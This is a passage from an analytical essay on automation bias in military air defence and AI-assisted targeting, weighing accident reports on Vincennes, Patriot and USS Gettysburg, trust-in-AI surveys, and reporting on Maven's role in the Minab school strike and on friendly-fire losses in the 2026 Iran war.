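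Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita described the Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human, and the two systems did differ in how much control they gave operators. Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and the ship's standing orders allowed only the captain or the tactical action officer to release weapons. The crew could switch individual automatic rules on or off. One rule queried nearby tracks by IFF every minute, and another labelled very high and very fast tracks as assumed enemies. Patriot's automatic mode was closer to all or nothing. Hawley considers this its main fault because it gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

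| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis aboard Vincennes in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong identity | Software that classified tracks as missiles | An operator who attached an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft |
| Correct information within the crew's reach | Little, in the Tornado case | Altitude and IFF mode on several consoles |
| Last human step before launch | For the F/A-18, an order to make launchers ready | The captain turned a key |
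| Experience of those involved | Short training, frequent changes of job | The captain's air-defence adviser had served aboard for five years |

The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, because the crew were wrong and the computer was right. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. A Patriot crew that relied on its computer alone in 2003 would have fired. The experience of the adviser on Vincennes did not help either, because he trusted reports from petty officers he knew to be reliable. Crews need a quick way to check a spoken report or a label against the evidence behind it, because telling them to trust the software more, or to trust it less, will not by itself make them safer.

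The Army also could not simply have copied the Navy, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step of an engagement. Hawley accepts that a large attack would require a high level of automation. But he objects to using that much automation where friendly aircraft are flying, with crews who have not learned when the system's labels are likely to be wrong.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

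The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg faced almost the same problem as the imaginary crew watching track 1234. They were defending a carrier at night as its jets returned and the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked with missiles and drones. Some unknown contacts did turn out to be missiles. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones at around that time.

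The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The timeline below combines accounts from Marine Corps Times and TWZ. Times are in Zulu (UTC), which puts the shootdown on 21 December.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Link 16 deteriorates and the IFF equipment fails repeatedly |
| Preceding 45 days | Gettysburg spends only seven days with the carrier group |
| 18 December | Gettysburg arrives in the Red Sea theatre |
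| 21 December, about 17:00 | The carrier's jets leave to strike targets in Yemen; Gettysburg had no part in planning the mission |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders assign more of the strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before 23:25 | Observers on Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have landed; two returning F/A-18s have the label "unknown" |
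| 23:25 | A lawyer on the carrier group's staff notices friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles; one hits an F/A-18 after its crew eject, and the other passes just behind a second jet |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to hold or cease fire |

The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Both missiles had left within about a minute of the first report, so the nearly five minutes without an order did not cause the hit. The delay mattered because it left a crew that had already fired twice in error free to fire again.

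The link outage had ended more than two hours before the shootdown, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators also list a problem with the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, along with the faults in the ship's IFF. Because the watch did not know about the IFF faults, they could easily misread a missing reply. Suppose an unknown contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that friendly jets answer a working IFF 95% of the time. A missing reply then raises the chance of a missile from 50% to about 95%:

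0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

If the ship's IFF is broken, no jet can answer, and the chance stays at 50%. The screen looks the same when a working IFF gets no answer, so the crew needed to know the condition of their own equipment as much as they needed to know about the aircraft.

The crew did have other evidence. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators found "multiple data points" that should have indicated that the jets were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigation criticised people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Such over-reliance is close to automation bias, except in the case of the IFF, because people cannot allow for a fault they do not know about.

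Investigators found that the captain, Justin Hodges, had low situation awareness (SA), and its causes probably began well before the contacts appeared. Commanders had reassigned strike jets to air defence, which surprised him enough that he called his superiors. The air-defence plan had not reached every unit, and the officer responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it. Because Hodges did not expect jets in a certain place and his staff believed they had all landed, he had less reason to question the label "unknown".

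Time apart also gave the two crews fewer chances to learn each other's habits. Besides the seven days out of 45, Gettysburg and the carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea during the deployment, according to Marine Corps Times. A member of the group's staff told investigators that joint training before the deployment lasted only two days and left no time to try a different method when something failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts the lack of integrated training first among the contributing causes.

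The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. A Navy official told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF software problem was not specific to Gettysburg or to cruisers.

### Operator error, design, training and maintenance

One way to judge how far operators were at fault is to compare them with others in similar conditions. The crew of Sides assessed the Iranian airliner correctly, which counts against the crew of Vincennes, although Sides was not in the aircraft's path. The comparison favors the Patriot operators, because different crews made similar mistakes in later tests. Replacing the director who ordered the launchers to ready would therefore not have removed the problem. On Gettysburg, the IFF fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown, since it also affected other types of ship. It was much more dangerous when combined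 with an unaware watch team, little joint practice and a confused plan.

A small change might have prevented each accident without requiring more capable people. On Vincennes, an IFF display that followed the selected aircraft would probably have prevented the F-14 report, and showing altitude on the large screen might have exposed the false descent. The inquiry recommended that the Navy examine both changes. A clear warning that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18 over Iraq. On Gettysburg, a sign reading "IFF not working" might have led someone to ask for another check.

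Better displays would not have guaranteed a different result, however. The captain's adviser on Vincennes had the correct altitude on his own console and did not look at it. Crowe may also be right that Rogers would have fired even at an unlabelled aircraft. If so, the instruction to assume that tracks from Iran were hostile mattered more than display design, and better displays would not have changed that instruction.

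Maintenance mattered more in the Gettysburg shootdown than in the other two. The inquiry found that Aegis was working exceptionally well on Vincennes, whereas sailors on Gettysburg had reported several kinds of IFF fault. The carrier group did little about the faults, and they were not properly reported up the chain of command. A fault becomes more than a maintenance problem when a crew uses the equipment without knowing that it is faulty. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the group's total accumulated risk.

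Official responses have not always matched the diagnosed causes. A few weeks before the Vincennes report came out, Pentagon sources were blaming the operators and not Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. When the report was released, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that no one would be disciplined and that the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He also withdrew a censure that Crist had given one officer, U.S. Department of Defense documents show. The Pentagon thus attributed the mistakes to the operators without finding them culpable, and changed equipment that had worked as designed.

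### What an accident report can prove

Accident reports are most reliable about what equipment recorded. Shortly after the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares this account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three claims. Crowe's account had followed the crew's reports. Without the tapes, an inquiry would have had to rely on many sincere witnesses who agreed that the aircraft was descending, although it was not.

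Reports are weaker on what people were thinking. Nobody tested Hodges's SA at 23:25, so investigators had to infer it from what he did and said. If they inferred that it was low mainly because he fired at a friendly jet, the finding only restates the accident. It becomes an explanation when they identify something specific he did not know that changed his decision, such as the state of the IFF equipment. The psychological explanation for the descent reported on Vincennes has the same weakness. "Scenario fulfillment" fits the evidence, but so does confusion between range and altitude, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

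The two Navy inquiries also judged their captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and used, much of which was wrong. The Gettysburg investigators measured Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. Rogers's decision would probably also have been wrong by the Gettysburg standard, because his ship's computer had the correct altitude and IFF mode. Hodges might have had a better defence under Fogarty's standard. Readers comparing the verdicts could easily mistake this difference in standards for a difference in the captains' conduct.

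Hindsight makes the stricter standard harder to apply fairly. Investigators who know that an aircraft was friendly can pick out every clue that pointed that way, but the crew saw those clues mixed with misleading ones, some of which would have been right in an actual raid. Investigators can reduce this bias by listing all the evidence on the screens at each moment, as Fogarty's timeline largely does, and by asking officers who do not know the outcome what they would have done.

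Readers outside the Navy cannot check how well the Gettysburg investigators did this. Their report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together on accidents in the carrier group, according to Breaking Defense. The Navy removed names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Most readers get even the published parts second-hand, and the quotations differ. TWZ quotes the finding that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", while Breaking Defense quotes it as "neither reasonable nor prudent". Hodges left the ship in January 2025. He had completed a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times, and the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause.

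The Navy's own officers also led the investigations in both cases. That gives investigators access and expertise, but also reasons to protect the service, an ally or a weapon programme. Their findings may still be accurate. Wikoff's criticism of his own decisions, for example, is more credible because he had an interest in leaving it out.

Accident reports cannot supply error rates. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, or 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also excludes friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely, so it does not measure a pilot's risk on a single flight. The Gettysburg case has the same gap, because to learn how dangerous an unnoticed IFF failure is, the Navy would also have to count the nights when a ship's IFF failed, the watch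 did not know, and every jet landed safely.

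## Surveys and reports from wartime use

Surveys can provide the large samples that accident reports lack, because thousands of people can answer the same questions, but respondents face no consequences for a bad answer. Wartime reports concern real decisions, but they usually come from officials who choose what to reveal, and outsiders have no tapes or logs to check them against.

### An aircraft-identification experiment in nine countries

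Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later did to about 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In both experiments, participants could change their answer after an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random.

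People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two choices, so it would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, and people probably gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. They switched more often in harder rounds and when they had done badly during practice. They also switched more often for an AI than for a human if the adviser was "still undergoing testing", but more often for a human if the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

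Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by what people had read or heard about AI, and experience by their use of AI applications and programming. They estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
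|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret this as a "beginner's bubble", in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and those who know a lot are more balanced.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The estimates for the combined score come from a fitted curve, in which B is the score from 0 to 1 and c is a constant:

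log-odds of switching = c + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The curve peaks at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. It falls to 16% only at a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it is roughly 19%. The best-informed participants therefore relied on AI about as much as the least informed. Few participants were this well informed, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31.

Switching shows that participants relied on the advice, but not that they relied on it too much, because they could not know it was random. The results for people who had done badly in practice are a better sign of calibration. Of these participants, those with the least AI background went from a wrong answer to a right one in about half of the switches that affected accuracy, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

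Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. In the later West Point experiment, however, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as people of similar age and education.

### What officers say, and what they might do

There is much less evidence on serving officers. Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the U.S. military. In this kind of survey, people judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow have also surveyed cadets about AI in future wars. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it. They say researchers still need to test non-commissioned officers, other services and officers in mid-career or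 later on an actual task.

Even sincere answers may be a poor guide to conduct. In the West Point comparison, cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the public followed wrong advice much more often. Beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who did so. In the nine-country data, the coefficient for sentiment towards AI is negative in all four regressions that include it, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most of them, although Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with positive attitudes rely on AI more.

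The trust questions in these surveys asked about AI in general, for example whether it is exciting, sinister or more accurate than humans. An officer deciding what to do about a radar track needs to know whether a particular program confuses returning fighters with missiles. Pressure also limits how far people can act on their beliefs. An officer who firmly believes that a person should check every recommendation may not have time to check them all on a staff that has to approve hundreds of targets by morning.

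### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States began its 2026 war against Iran with that kind of workload, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the region, prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for targeting and for following operations. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

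On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

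According to these officials, the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated the two by about 2017. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with the other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

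The officials also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. A survey of trust in Maven could easily have missed this, because the staff apparently misunderstood what the software checked, not just how accurate it was.

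Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to its software as the cause. Both this reply and the officials' account could be true, since software can work as specified while its users assume it does more. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. CENTCOM needs to know how many bad targets the function misses, because its staff now have more reason to trust a target that has no warning attached.

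People could also have caught the error. If 99.5% of the database entries for 1,000 targets were correct, five would be wrong. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the officials, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

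### What is confirmed about Minab

The allegations do not all rest on equally good evidence.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base years before the strike | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can examine |
| U.S. missiles hit the school | Unnamed U.S. officials and a UN mission; Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database | Unnamed officials |
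| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence; Palantir denies fault |

The officers who chose the targets may never have seen the 2019 note, so "ignored", the word some press reports use for warnings, may be the wrong word for it. In that case, the remedy would be to connect the two systems, not to tell officers to pay more attention.

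The age of the images is also unclear. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it, in which case newer images would not help.

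Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* takes its list of failures from Bloomberg, so it is not an independent source. The officials may also have their own interests. Blaming software or staff cuts draws attention away from whoever set the deadline, though the officials also blamed the compressed schedule.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The finding concerns what the United States should have checked and does not establish what Maven's users believed.

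The Pentagon's report could answer that question, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by 6 December 2026. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had ruled out publication before 3 November. Over-reliance on Maven therefore remains an allegation by people who say they know the findings.

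### Testimony about Lavender

In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent only seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that officers approved names in seconds was probably wrong. On that account, the outcome depended on how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. Approval in seconds would mean that officers did not really review the names, whereas with a low threshold, even a careful officer who followed the rules would have approved targets on weak evidence.

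### A tool credited with saving aircraft

American commanders also credit AI with protecting their own crews in the Iran war, which they call Epic Fury. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley said people would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to move top-secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit or a drone's control station. He said a small team used AI tools, under human supervision, to convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds.

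Such a gain could plausibly matter. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter the range of a missile battery before the warning arrives, but only about a sixth of a nautical mile in three seconds. The tool as Conley described it also delivers information without choosing an action, and the Link 16 trials of the 1990s showed how much fighter pilots can gain from faster information.

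Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he did not present the data. Counting saved aircraft requires estimating what would have happened without the warnings, because a crew that changed course might have passed safely anyway or heard about the threat by radio. The command could count the warnings that led crews to change route, the threats that proved real, the false warnings, and the details that the software wrongly removed. Conley described the benefit as better "situational awareness", but his figures measure delivery time, not what crews understood.

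### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The war's best-known friendly-fire incident happened on its third day. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three U.S. F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service later listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the type of loss but does not explain why it happened.

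According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, people familiar with preliminary information believe that a Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles, and that a ground battery is no longer the main explanation. CENTCOM declined to comment, but its phrase "air defenses" could refer to either. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If this is right, Kuwaiti forces labeled the aircraft hostile before carefully identifying them, much as the crew of the Vincennes treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

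### Would a better network have prevented it?

Laird (2026), in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames the incident on separate national air pictures. He argues that it would probably not have happened if the coalition had used the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a U.S. Army network that combines data from many radars and passes it to whichever launcher is best placed to fire. His account of the event is unreliable. He writes that the Kuwaitis mistook the F-15Es for incoming missiles and that none was hit, although CENTCOM had announced months earlier that all three were lost.

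His argument could still be sound. American controllers presumably knew where their own fighters were, so someone probably had the correct identification. A network would have saved the aircraft if that identification had reached the person who fired, had arrived in time and had been believed. If each step had an 80% chance of success given the one before, the network would have had about a 51% chance (0.8³) of preventing the shootdown, which is too low to justify "likely". And if a fighter pilot fired, connecting ground radars to ground launchers would not have been enough, because the identification also had to reach the cockpit.

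A network could also have spread the mistake. If Kuwaiti operators had entered the F-15Es as hostile and nobody had challenged the entry, other crews would have seen three hostile tracks. A network cannot share what no sensor has detected, either. About 21 hours before the shootdown, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Army's review found that radar had not detected the drone, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck. Defenders who know that drones are getting through have reason to fire sooner at doubtful contacts, though no public evidence shows that this influenced the Kuwaitis.

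A later incident weakens the idea that separate national pictures are the main problem, because both aircraft involved belonged to U.S. forces. On 4 December 2026, a U.S. F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports the same statement. CENTCOM has not said whether the aircraft's data links were working, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

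Laird also cites successful IBCS flight tests, but the tests he describes are engagements. They show that the network can help a launcher hit its target, not how often a crew using it would hold fire on a friendly aircraft. Investigators of the Kuwait case would need to establish whether the F-15Es responded to IFF queries, what label the person who fired could see, and what data the American network held at that moment. A better network would not have helped if the Kuwaiti display already showed the correct identity.
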